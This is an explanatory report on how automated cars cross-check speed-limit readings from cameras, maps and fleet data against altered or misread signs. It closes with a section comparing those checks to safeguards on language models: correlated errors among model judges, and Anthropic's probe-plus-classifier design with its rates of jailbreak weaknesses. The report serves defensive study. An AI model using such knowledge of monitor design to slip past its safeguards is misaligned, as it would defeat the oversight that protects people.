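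Reputation systems give more weight to contributors with a good record. Tempelmeier and Demidova use an account's age and previous edits to detect vandalism, because building up a false history takes time. Their software also checks for signs of careless or destructive editing, such as mass deletions. Changing one valid speed limit to another would show few of these signs. Reputation systems also make it harder for newcomers to contribute, and they fail when cars with good records all misread the same sign.

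Using cameras from several suppliers addresses the shared error directly. If a share s of the reporting cars has vulnerable software and the altered sign fools those cars in a share f of passes, the wrong number wins a majority on average only when

s × f > 0.5

With f = 0.58, the vulnerable cars would have to make up more than 86 percent of the fleet. If the sign always fools them, just over half is enough. A rule that accepts any three matching reports provides much less protection, because six vulnerable cars out of 100 would produce an average of 3.5 wrong reports.

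Mixing suppliers requires carmakers to share data with competitors. The server also has to combine readings from cameras of different quality, which Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues leave to future work. Two brands may also buy the same camera, and even different cameras can share a weakness, as suggested by the AI-generated signs that fooled cars from two brands. A map maker could record which camera software confirmed each limit, so that a car doesn't treat agreement from its own kind of camera as independent evidence.

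Official records can expose a false change because they don't depend on reading the sign. If cars report 80 and the legal order sets a limit of 50, the map maker can hold the change until someone inspects the sign. But inspections cost money, many roads have no digital record, and a wrong record could block a genuine change.

A map maker can also wait before accepting a change, and check that cars still report it at the end of the waiting period. Suppose an altered sign has the same chance of repair every day and lasts τ days on average. The share of altered signs still in place after D days is exp(−D/τ). The delay also adds to the share of outdated limits. If 10 percent of limits change each year, it adds about 0.10 × D/365:

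| Waiting period | Altered signs left, if they last 10 days on average | Altered signs left, if they last 100 days on average | Additional outdated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50% | 93% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 30 days | 5% | 74% | 0.8 percentage points |
| 90 days | 0.01% | 41% | 2.5 percentage points |

Waiting therefore works well against a conspicuous alteration but poorly against a small strip of tape that nobody reports. It also keeps most brief roadworks out of the map. A map maker could delay only increases in the speed limit. New 30 km/h zones would then reach cars without the wait, but a false 30 km/h limit on a motorway would enter the map just as quickly.

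## Driving with detailed maps and driving with few

The more a car relies on a shared map, the more harm a wrong entry can do, and companies disagree about how much a car should rely on one. Some give the car a high-definition (HD) map, which records features such as lanes and traffic lights to within centimeters, and have the car compare it with what its sensors detect. Others have the car work out the road from its sensors as it drives and use only a light navigation map to find the route.

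Many systems fall between the two. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, uses "sparse maps" and gives its sensors priority when they conflict with the map, a rule it calls "perception over priors". A prior is a starting assumption, made before the sensors read the road. When the stored map is wrong, the truck builds a temporary one as it drives, until the stored map matches the road again.

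Companies often call a system "mapless" when it has no HD map, but most such systems still use a navigation map.

### What four companies use

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies heavily on maps. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls HD maps a powerful prior and treats them as one more input alongside the sensors. The maps help in poor visibility and leave more computing power for anything new, such as a temporary stop sign. Waymo's driving model also produces HD maps, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). On the podcast Cheeky Pint, co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov said the system explicitly represents signs and speed limits, among other things, which allows extra safety checks while the car drives. None of these sources explains which value prevails when a stored limit and a sign differ.

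Tesla relies mainly on cameras but tells owners to install the latest maps for greater accuracy. In the United States, the car chooses its speed using navigation data, past data from other Teslas, surrounding traffic, posted limits and the driver's chosen profile, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. In Europe, according to another edition of the same document, the detected limit and the driver's offset set a maximum speed, which an optional function can adjust to suit the scene. The car may drive more slowly than this maximum.

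Mobileye's *Product Portfolio 2024* (2024) lists a basic system that meets the EU's ISA rules with cameras alone, and more advanced systems that add the company's fleet-built map. In July 2026, Mobileye (2026) announced that the map covered more than 95 percent of public roads in the United States and Europe. The announcement mentions lanes, signals and average driving speeds, but not legal speed limits. However, a video outline on Self Driving Cars 360 lists an "Intelligent Speed Assist Map" among the map products.

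The word "mapless" can be misleading, because driving software that works without HD maps may still need ordinary map data. The Chinese carmaker XPENG advertises its VLA 2.0 driving software as needing neither HD maps nor lidar. But in July 2026, XPENG (2026) wrote that outside China the software "must rely on map data and navigation maneuvers", which Google will supply. According to Electrek, XPENG's own navigation lacks coverage and up-to-date data in Western markets.

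| Company | Map | Documented source of speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | HD map | Explicit limits in the driving model, origin not specified |
| Tesla | Navigation map | Cameras and map data |
| Mobileye | None in the basic system, fleet-built map in others | Cameras alone, or cameras and a map |
| XPENG | Navigation map, from Google outside China | Cameras and a map in the G9 model, not specified for VLA 2.0 |

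Euro NCAP found that the G9 combines speed limits from map data with camera readings to handle fixed, variable and temporary signs.

### How the choice affects sign checking

Without a stored speed limit, a car with cameras, lidar and radar still depends on its cameras to read the number on a sign. Lidar measures shapes and radar measures movement, so Waymo relies on cameras to read street signs. Lidar could show that a projected sign has no physical plate, but not that tape has turned a 35 into an 85.

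Dolgov explained on Cheeky Pint that one Waymo model combines the signals from all the car's sensors, so Waymo also doesn't compare separate conclusions from them. Combining the signals can reveal things that no single sensor shows clearly. In one case, faint lidar reflections from under a bus were enough for the car to detect a pedestrian on the other side. However, with only a combined result, the software can't flag disagreements between sensors.

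A car can detect more errors if its map stores the position of each sign. If the map shows a sign 40 meters ahead and the camera has a clear view but finds nothing, someone may have hidden or removed the sign. If the camera finds a sign where the map has none, the sign is either new or false. A navigation map that stores only a limit for each stretch of road can supply the right number when a sign is hidden, but the car can't use it to detect that the sign is missing.

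A detailed map can become a single point of failure. Unlike dirt on one car's windshield, a wrong map entry affects every car that passes and uses it. Waymo has a separate safety system that checks each planned path against physical constraints and traffic laws, but it would approve driving at 80 in a 50 zone if it took the limit from the same wrong entry as the driving model. Waymo does not disclose where the safety system gets its limits.

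Past speeds of other cars, which Tesla uses and Mobileye collects, could partly replace a stored limit. If earlier cars drove at about 35 mph on a street, a reading of 85 is suspicious, and tape on the sign doesn't change the earlier speeds. But checking against past speeds is weak at catching small errors because drivers often exceed the limit. It would also make a correct reading in a new 30 km/h zone look wrong until enough cars had driven there at the lower speed. Tesla does not say whether it uses past speeds to reject sign readings.

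Some systems may have no camera reading to check. A pure end-to-end network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, so it may never represent the speed limit as a number. To make a check possible, the manufacturer would have to train the network to output the limit as well, and make sure that this number is the one that affects the car's speed.

### Changed and unmapped roads

When a road changes, a car with an HD map has to detect that the map is wrong. Waymo (2020) described how its cars compared live sensor data with the map and could respond to a change by taking another route and alerting the rest of the fleet. A car without an HD map has less stored data that can go out of date, but if it misses a new sign, it may use an old limit from its navigation map.

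Waymo's cars failed to recognize some changed roads in 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted to NHTSA, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles.

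The report attributes the problem to the software, not the map: the software failed to recognize construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Still, the Phoenix closures were planned, so the cars could have received them as data, and signs were posted. Waymo's remedy is to improve both recognition on the road and advance identification of planned work. The cars also now slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which protects workers even before they have resolved the conflict.

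Kodiak's rule of trusting the sensors over the map suits genuine roadworks, but if applied to speed limits, it would also put an altered sign ahead of a correct map. A company can avoid this by setting separate rules for different features. For example, the car could use its sensors alone for cones and lane closures but require a second source before accepting a higher speed limit.

A robotaxi company can decline to offer service on unmapped roads, but a carmaker whose customers drive everywhere cannot, so its cars must either rely on the camera or assume a default limit there. An older Tesla Model Y manual lists areas without GPS or map data among the places where the car's speed-limit warnings may not work properly.

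### Cost, coverage and freshness

Critics of maps argue that they cost too much. Automotive Interiors World reports Mobileye's claim that combining cameras with simple maps for ISA raises costs and makes the system harder to integrate. To address this in more advanced systems, Mobileye uses customers' cars to survey roads. More than 8 million vehicles supplied data covering 34 billion miles in 2025. The United States and Europe have very roughly 8 million miles of public road, so if all that driving took place there and was spread evenly, each mile would get about 12 passes a day. Traffic is concentrated on main roads, however, so a quiet residential street with a new 30 km/h limit would get far fewer.

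A second argument is that a car without HD maps can drive in more places. Waymo planned to start mapping Munich in autumn 2026 for a service in late 2027, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. But mapping is only part of the preparation. Dolgov said Waymo also needs to collect data, adapt the system and validate it before it can operate in London or Tokyo.

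Tesla's experience also suggests that maps are not the main obstacle to driverless service. Elon Musk predicted in 2025 that Tesla's robotaxis would be available to half the US population by the end of that year. The Standard's *Tesla's once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that by July 2026 the service had reached only a handful of cities beyond Austin, often just their outlying areas. The coverage argument is stronger for supervised driving. Tesla reports 10.5 billion km driven on public roads with its supervised system, far more than any company's robotaxis have driven, and lists eight countries and territories where the system is available.

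Critics also argue that roads change faster than anyone can map them. Nuro, a delivery-robot and self-driving company, replies in *Exploring HD Mapping That Scales* that many mapped features stayed the same for months or years, so companies could detect the isolated changes and have people repair the map. But Nuro makes an exception for construction sites, where a wrong speed limit endangers workers. A feature that stays the same for years can also change overnight, as the default speed limit did in Wales.

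Maps can also help a company respond quickly to a problem unrelated to mapping. In another 2026 recall, Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo updated the vehicles' maps and tightened its weather restrictions while it developed a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

### The safety argument

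Waymo's vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and Thirumalai said it had published its lessons to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has argued for end-to-end systems. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla once used separate, explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but found it very hard to write human values into code.

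This dispute is mostly about how the software is structured rather than about maps, since an end-to-end network can use a map as input and a modular system can drive without one. Waymo also trains its model end to end, but adds explicit objects and road features that a separate system can check. For speed limits, explicit values matter as much as the map, because a stored limit of 50 is a useful check only if the software has an explicit reading, such as 80, to compare it with.

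### Comparisons with and without maps

In these statements, none of the four companies gives results for the same car with a current map, an outdated map and no map. Tesla writes that recent maps improve accuracy but doesn't say by how much. Mobileye claims that its camera-only ISA performs better than map-based systems, whereas TomTom, which sells maps, drew the opposite conclusion from Euro NCAP's 2019 scores. The drives in France by Puthon and colleagues are more informative because they compared the sources on the same roads. The improved combination of sources did better overall than the map alone, but those results are from 2011 and concern a display, not a car that drives itself.

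Research on detecting map changes has had little realistic data. Many researchers take a correct map and alter it artificially, for example by deleting or moving features. *ArgoTweak* (2025) explains that real changes are related in ways these artificial errors are not, so models trained on artificial errors struggle on real roads. The project pairs recorded sensor data and correct current maps with hand-made outdated maps, and relabels a set of real changes for testing. The same problem could affect tests of speed-limit checks. A new 30 km/h zone may bring new signs at every entrance, narrower lanes and fresh markings, but a test that changes one random number in the map gives the car only one clue.

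Real changes are also rare compared with ordinary detection errors. Suppose a fleet passes the same 1,000 speed-limit signs every day and 10 percent of the limits change each year. An average of 0.27 signs will change per day. If the software wrongly reports a change at 1 percent of unchanged signs, it will produce about ten false alarms a day, and about 97 percent of its reports will be wrong. A car that switched to its camera reading after every such report would mostly replace correct limits with wrong ones.

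### Crash and compliance data

Crash figures cannot settle the argument about maps, because the systems differ in too many other ways. Waymo estimates that its cars prevented injuries to at least 841 people over 270 million miles without a human driver. Those cars have lidar and radar, and the company chooses where they operate. Tesla's supervised system has no lidar or radar, and a human driver can correct its mistakes, so its crash rate measures the software and the driver together.

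The choice of comparison also changes the result. In North America, Tesla counted 0.118 major collisions per million highway miles with the supervised system on, 45 percent lower than the 0.213 for Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. But the rate for people driving Teslas in Europe was 0.117, almost the same as the supervised system's rate in North America. Tesla separates the figures by type of road but acknowledges that it can't control for weather, time of day or traffic density, all of which may affect when drivers switch the system on.

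Even a perfect sign check might not visibly change Tesla's collision figures. Tesla counted 49 major collisions over 82 million miles on local streets in North America, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate corresponds to 36 to 65 collisions over that distance. If wrong speed limits contributed to 2 percent of the 49, eliminating those errors would prevent about one collision.

Compliance data are more relevant, but only if they show the car's speed relative to the actual limit. Tesla examined 708 random European samples in which the car exceeded the limit it had detected. A car that detected a limit of 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone and drove at 44 km/h, the average speed in the Belgian test, would be excluded because it did not exceed the detected limit.

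Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities have a similar gap. The company reports a pass rate of over 99 percent in more than 230,000 scenarios, including school zones and low-speed residential streets. A scenario counts as a failure only if the safety driver takes over, so a car using the wrong speed limit can still pass if the driver doesn't notice.

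## Sign misreading under the safety standard ISO 21448

A car can adopt the wrong speed limit while its camera, computer and brakes all work as designed. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions, on the assumption that the intended function is itself safe. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) complements it by covering the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 applies to driver assistance as well as self-driving cars, so it covers cruise control that takes its speed from the perceived limit.

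### Hazards without a fault

A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the specification or performance that can make a fault-free system dangerous. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out, so the system cannot process it. A classifier that sometimes reads a worn 50 sign as an 80 has a performance insufficiency.

The weakness has no effect until a triggering condition activates it, such as low sun on the worn sign. In the standard's own example, an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

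The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, illustrated here with invented examples:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The camera reads a clean 50 sign and the map agrees | A truck ahead carries an 80 sticker that the camera accepts |
| Unknown | The camera correctly reads a sign design that nobody tested | An advertisement resembles an 80 sign in a way that nobody has considered |

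*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how engineers shrink the hazardous areas by looking for unknown dangerous scenarios, then changing the system until those scenarios are no longer dangerous.

### A car that adopts 80 in a 50 zone

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, summarize the standard's process. Suppose a manufacturer applies it to cruise control that adopts a new limit without asking the driver. On a street limited to 50 km/h, the camera reads 80 and the car accelerates.

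The manufacturer first assesses the hazard without regard to its cause. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 8 meters per second squared, a car doing 50 km/h stops in 26 meters. If a pedestrian steps out 26 meters ahead of a car doing 80 km/h, the car is still going 75 km/h when it reaches them. The severity is therefore in the highest class. Exposure, which measures how often the car is in a situation where the error could cause harm, is also high because cars pass pedestrians on such streets every day.

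Controllability depends on the driver. At 1.5 meters per second squared, the car takes about five and a half seconds to accelerate from 50 to 80 km/h, which gives an attentive driver enough time to brake. McAfee's driver braked in time but was expecting the error. Under the standard, the manufacturer can skip the analysis of causes only if the hazard causes no injury or drivers can generally control it, and neither is true here.

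The next step is to find the causes. Kia's manual already lists several possible triggering conditions, including dirty signs, signs between the main road and an exit, and signs attached to other vehicles. Each calls for a different cross-check:

| Triggering condition | Functional insufficiency | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt makes a 50 look like an 80 | The classifier is not accurate enough | Map limit |
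| An 80 sign for a neighboring road is in view | The software assigns the sign to the wrong road | Map limit, if the car has identified its own road |
| A truck carries an 80 sticker | The specification has no rule for signs on vehicles | Size and motion of the sign |
| The limit fell from 80 to 50, and the trip starts beyond the sign | The map is out of date | Radio message or reports from other cars |

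How long an error lasts also matters. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that the standard lacks the concepts to describe this, and propose working backward from dangerous vehicle behavior to the pattern of errors that would cause it. For example, if the manufacturer tolerates an overshoot of 5 km/h, the false 80 may control the car's speed for at most 0.9 seconds. A single wrong frame would meet that requirement in a car without memory, but could violate it in a car that stores the reading until the next sign.

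### The published analysis of speed assistance

In *Validation of Safety of the Intended Functionality for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Khan and Vijay applied the 2019 predecessor of the standard to ISA. They examined the opposite error, in which the car slows down for a false limit and the vehicle behind runs into it. They identified misread signs as the trigger and added a check of the sign reading against a high-definition map. If the two limits differ, the car alerts the driver to take over speed control.

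One test scenario has a car traveling at 100 km/h with another close behind. The camera mistakes the number of lives saved, shown on a billboard, for a speed limit. Comparing the reading with the map reveals the mismatch, and the driver gets an alert. Other scenarios cover fog and darkness.

Khan and Vijay conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they give little evidence for this. They report no error rates and assume the map is correct. Their remedy also relies on the driver, although they noted in their own hazard assessment that the driver might trust the system and react too late.

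If the car falsely reads 80 in a 50 zone, it can avoid this problem by staying at 50 until the driver confirms the increase. Under a recital in the ISA regulation, which Lexaris reproduces, real numerical signs "should always take precedence" over other information in the vehicle. The display should therefore still show 80 while cruise control keeps the car at 50.

The manufacturer then has to repeat the analysis, because the change creates new hazards. For example, if the limit really has risen to 80, the car travels too slowly for the traffic behind it. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse caused by overconfidence in the system, such as a driver confirming increases without looking.

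### From a risk target to component targets

The manufacturer also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose it allows one uncorrected acceleration to a false 80 per 10 million km on such streets. The car passes two signs per kilometer, misreads one in 10,000 as 80, and has a map that misses 5 percent of these errors. If the driver fails to correct 1 percent of the remaining cases, the rate is

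2 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 per km

This just meets the target. A camera that makes half as many errors, paired with a driver who misses twice the share of them, would also meet it, so a supplier cannot tell from the target alone how good the camera must be. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the standard for giving little guidance on how to derive component targets from a vehicle-level risk target, which the standard suggests doing for systems that drive without constant supervision.

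Verification should then include the combinations of conditions that the calculation depends on. Testing dirty signs with a perfect map, and then clean signs with an old map, would not show what happens when the sign reading and the map are both wrong.

### When redundancy deserves credit

A second source, such as a map, reduces risk only if the car uses it to prevent the error. The standard calls a weakness that can cause hazardous behavior by itself a single-point functional insufficiency. A multiple-point functional insufficiency causes such behavior only in combination with weaknesses in other components. If the car always follows the camera when the camera and map disagree, misreading signs is still a single-point insufficiency. If the car raises its speed only when both sources agree on a higher limit, a misreading can make it accelerate only when the map is also wrong.

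The size of the benefit depends on whether the sources fail independently. Suppose the camera is wrong at 5 percent of signs and the map at 3 percent. If the errors are independent, both are wrong at

0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, or 0.15 percent of signs

Now suppose that a tenth of the map's errors have a cause that also makes the camera fail. This common-cause failure affects 0.3 percent of signs. The remaining errors, 4.7 percent for the camera and 2.7 percent for the map, still coincide by chance:

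0.003 + 0.047 × 0.027 = 0.0043, or 0.43 percent

A small shared portion therefore nearly triples the rate of joint failure:

| Share of map errors that also affect the camera | Both sources wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| 1% | 0.18% |
| 10% | 0.43% |
| 50% | 1.55% |
| All | 3.00% |

A shared cause can increase undetected errors even more. Two sources that fail independently often give different wrong values, and the car can detect the disagreement. If the wrong values match in one case out of five, independent failures produce an undetected error at 0.03 percent of signs. A shared cause may give both sources the same wrong value every time. In that case, if a tenth of the map's errors are shared, undetected errors occur at about 0.33 percent of signs, 11 times as many.

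Several causes can affect both camera and map:

- The camera reads the sign for a parallel road, and a position error makes the car look up the limit for that same road.
- The car believes it is in the wrong country, so it applies the wrong unit to the sign and looks up the wrong default limit.
- A sign is missing, and the survey vehicle that supplied the map data found no sign there either.
- The car and the map maker's software both overlook a small plate that restricts a limit to trucks.
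- The map maker takes limits from cars with the same camera software, so the map confirms the camera's own mistake.

A manufacturer can test for shared causes by checking the map at signs that the camera misread. If the errors are independent, the map should be wrong at 3 percent of these signs, the same rate as elsewhere. In the example with a tenth of the map's errors shared, it would be wrong at 8.5 percent. Test cars would have to pass about 20,000 signs to collect 1,000 misreadings, but the difference between 30 map errors and 85 would be clear.

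### An altered sign falls between the standards

These calculations cover accidents. It is less clear which standard applies when someone deliberately alters a sign, for example with tape. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and its overview assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. But ISO 21448 does cover the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including passive infrastructure. Weather damage to a sign therefore clearly falls under ISO 21448, while deliberate damage could fall under either standard, even if it looks the same to the camera.

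ISO/SAE 21434 requires manufacturers to manage security risks during development but does not cover specific attacks, according to *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021). The standard therefore provides a method that manufacturers can apply to altered signs, but does not explicitly require them to do so. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) mentions an earlier study that used this method to assess attacks on traffic signs.

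In countries that apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), manufacturers must have a vehicle's cybersecurity approved under it. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency considers the regulation's requirements close to those of ISO/SAE 21434. The regulation's list of threats that every manufacturer must consider includes false satellite signals and false radio messages, but not altered road signs. According to Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars*, stickers on signs were outside the scope of the proposal that became the regulation.

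The closest entry on the list is manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. The suggested countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorized access, which doesn't help with a sign on a public road. Elsewhere the regulation suggests comparing data from different sources, but for falsified vehicle data such as mileage. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an approval authority could reasonably ask about altered signs.

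ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, addresses unsafe behavior caused by insufficient AI outputs, among other things. Pavlitska and colleagues write that it covers lack of robustness and recommends measures such as redundancy and robustness testing. A classifier that a strip of tape can fool lacks robustness. However, they credit a different standard, ANSI/UL 4600, with explicitly naming adversarial weaknesses.

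Some researchers want to analyze accidents and attacks together. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) argues that malicious signs are part of a car's operating environment and therefore matter for SOTIF. Pavlitska and colleagues combine the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 with the threat analysis from ISO/SAE 21434. They assign a high risk to a sticker that makes a car see an empty road, and rate the attack's feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close. These ratings are judgments rather than measured frequencies.

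A joint analysis still has to treat accidental misreadings differently from those caused by an attacker. A manufacturer can accept a rare accidental misreading because few cars will encounter it, but the average frequency of misreadings is a poor guide to the risk at a sign that an attacker has chosen.

A revision of ISO 21448 is under way, but the 2022 edition remains current. The German standards body DIN lists 14 October 2025 as the project's start date in *ISO/AWI 21448*. ISO's timetable shows that the project reached the working draft study stage on 3 July 2026. The project's listed scope still excludes cybersecurity threats, though this could change before publication. ISO/PAS 8800 has also been due for revision since February 2026, according to its ISO status.

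### Counting scenarios that nobody has thought of

Critics object that engineers cannot know how many hazardous scenarios they have missed. Adee argues in a doctoral thesis that engineers can never rule out being completely unaware of some conditions in open traffic. Wan (2025) writes in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* that even the search for triggering conditions lacks a mature systematic method. A long list of tested signs is therefore weak evidence that few dangerous ones remain.

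The standard's answer is to measure how often hazardous behavior occurs, which does not require a complete list of causes. A manufacturer sets a validation target, such as a certain number of hours or kilometers without hazardous behavior. If such events occur independently at a constant rate λ, the distance without an event needed for 95 percent confidence is

distance = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a limit of one event per 10 million km, the cars must drive 30 million km without an event. A hundred test cars, each covering 100,000 km a year, would need three years. The result would reflect unknown scenarios, but only as often as the test cars met them. It would not cover countries where the cars never drove or sign designs introduced later, and a major software update could make much of the evidence obsolete.

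Field monitoring extends the test to customers' cars. A million cars each driving 10,000 km a year cover 30 million km in just over a day. The 2022 edition added a clause on field monitoring, and manufacturers feed any new problem back into the analysis.

When the camera and the map give the same wrong limit, repeated corrections by drivers at one sign may be the only clue. These corrections should also be reported to the manufacturer's security staff, since the cause could be a misplaced sign or a strip of tape on the sign. UN Regulation No. 155 already requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles for attacks and report the results at least once a year.

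## What these cross-checks suggest for safeguards on AI models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also give wrong or dangerous outputs, and their developers surround them with checks that resemble the ones around a car's camera:

| Check on a camera reading | Similar check on a language model |
|---|---|
| Plausibility rule | Filter that blocks certain kinds of content |
| Agreement across video frames | Monitoring of the whole conversation |
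| Map limit | Comparison with outside facts |

The comparison fails because an error is harder to define in a model's text than in a sign reading. A speed limit has one right value from a short list, and an inspector can check the sign. A text can be true and still harmful, and whether it is harmful may depend on who asked for it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A filter cannot look up the right answer to such a request as a car looks up a speed limit in its map.

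Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) both connect language models with N-version programming, an older method in which several people write the same program separately and a majority vote among the versions decides the output. Neither discusses road signs, so the parallels with cars are an inference.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

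N-version programming works best if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

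The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. For example, four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not true when the computer rounds the numbers.

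Voting would still have helped. The published counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 of the million inputs. A single program would fail on about 19 times as many, but if the programs failed independently, at least two of the three would fail on only about one input. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may work, but less well than the theory predicts, and that other programs might give different results. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it.

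Testing cannot show whether very reliable programs fail independently, as Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two programs each fail on one input in a million, independence predicts one joint failure in a trillion inputs. Confirming a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 trillion tests without a joint failure.

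Combining AI-written programs also reduces failures, but by less than independent errors would allow. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a vote among three AI-written versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, by Nogueira and colleagues, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as expected if their errors were independent.

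### Language models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers from two public rankings of language models. In the first ranking, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

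Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing one layer of a safeguard with a better model may therefore make that layer less independent of the others. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this effect, because two accurate models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error.

Many developers use panels of models to judge the output of other models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes such a panel is worth:

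n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With φ at 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

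The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, while its best member alone was right on 71.8 percent. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the panel would have been right on about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected with independent errors. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time.

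Kohli deliberately included many items on which people had disagreed and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. On a different task, where the panel was right 89 percent of the time, the shortfall was about 8 percentage points instead of 22. The best single judge did better than the panel on that task, at 91 percent.

Later results also suggest that models tend to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best model's 90.5 percent. Selecting models for their diversity may not help much. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across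 Language Models* (2026) reports that groups chosen this way gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than groups of similar ability, but the confidence intervals for the difference include zero.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

A car gains more from a map than from a second camera pointed at the same sign. Similarly, a developer can add a layer that uses different information rather than adding another model that reads the same text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard of this kind, which Anthropic designed to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

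The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the numbers inside Claude while it writes an answer. The computer has to produce these numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing and can check every exchange. It sends about 5.5 percent of them to the second stage, a smaller language model that reads the request and the answer together. The final score is

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

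During training, the team also averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is similar to voting across video frames. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.4, so a single high score does not make a harmless answer look dangerous.

The team used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests to check how much the layers' errors differ. Scores from the probe and the small classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the second classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe. The team picked the best weights using the same test data, which can exaggerate the benefit, but equal weights worked nearly as well. This is the most direct evidence that adding a layer with a different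 source of information helps more than adding another of the same kind.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a weakness as high-risk if a single attack method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | High-risk weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
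| Earlier design, separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

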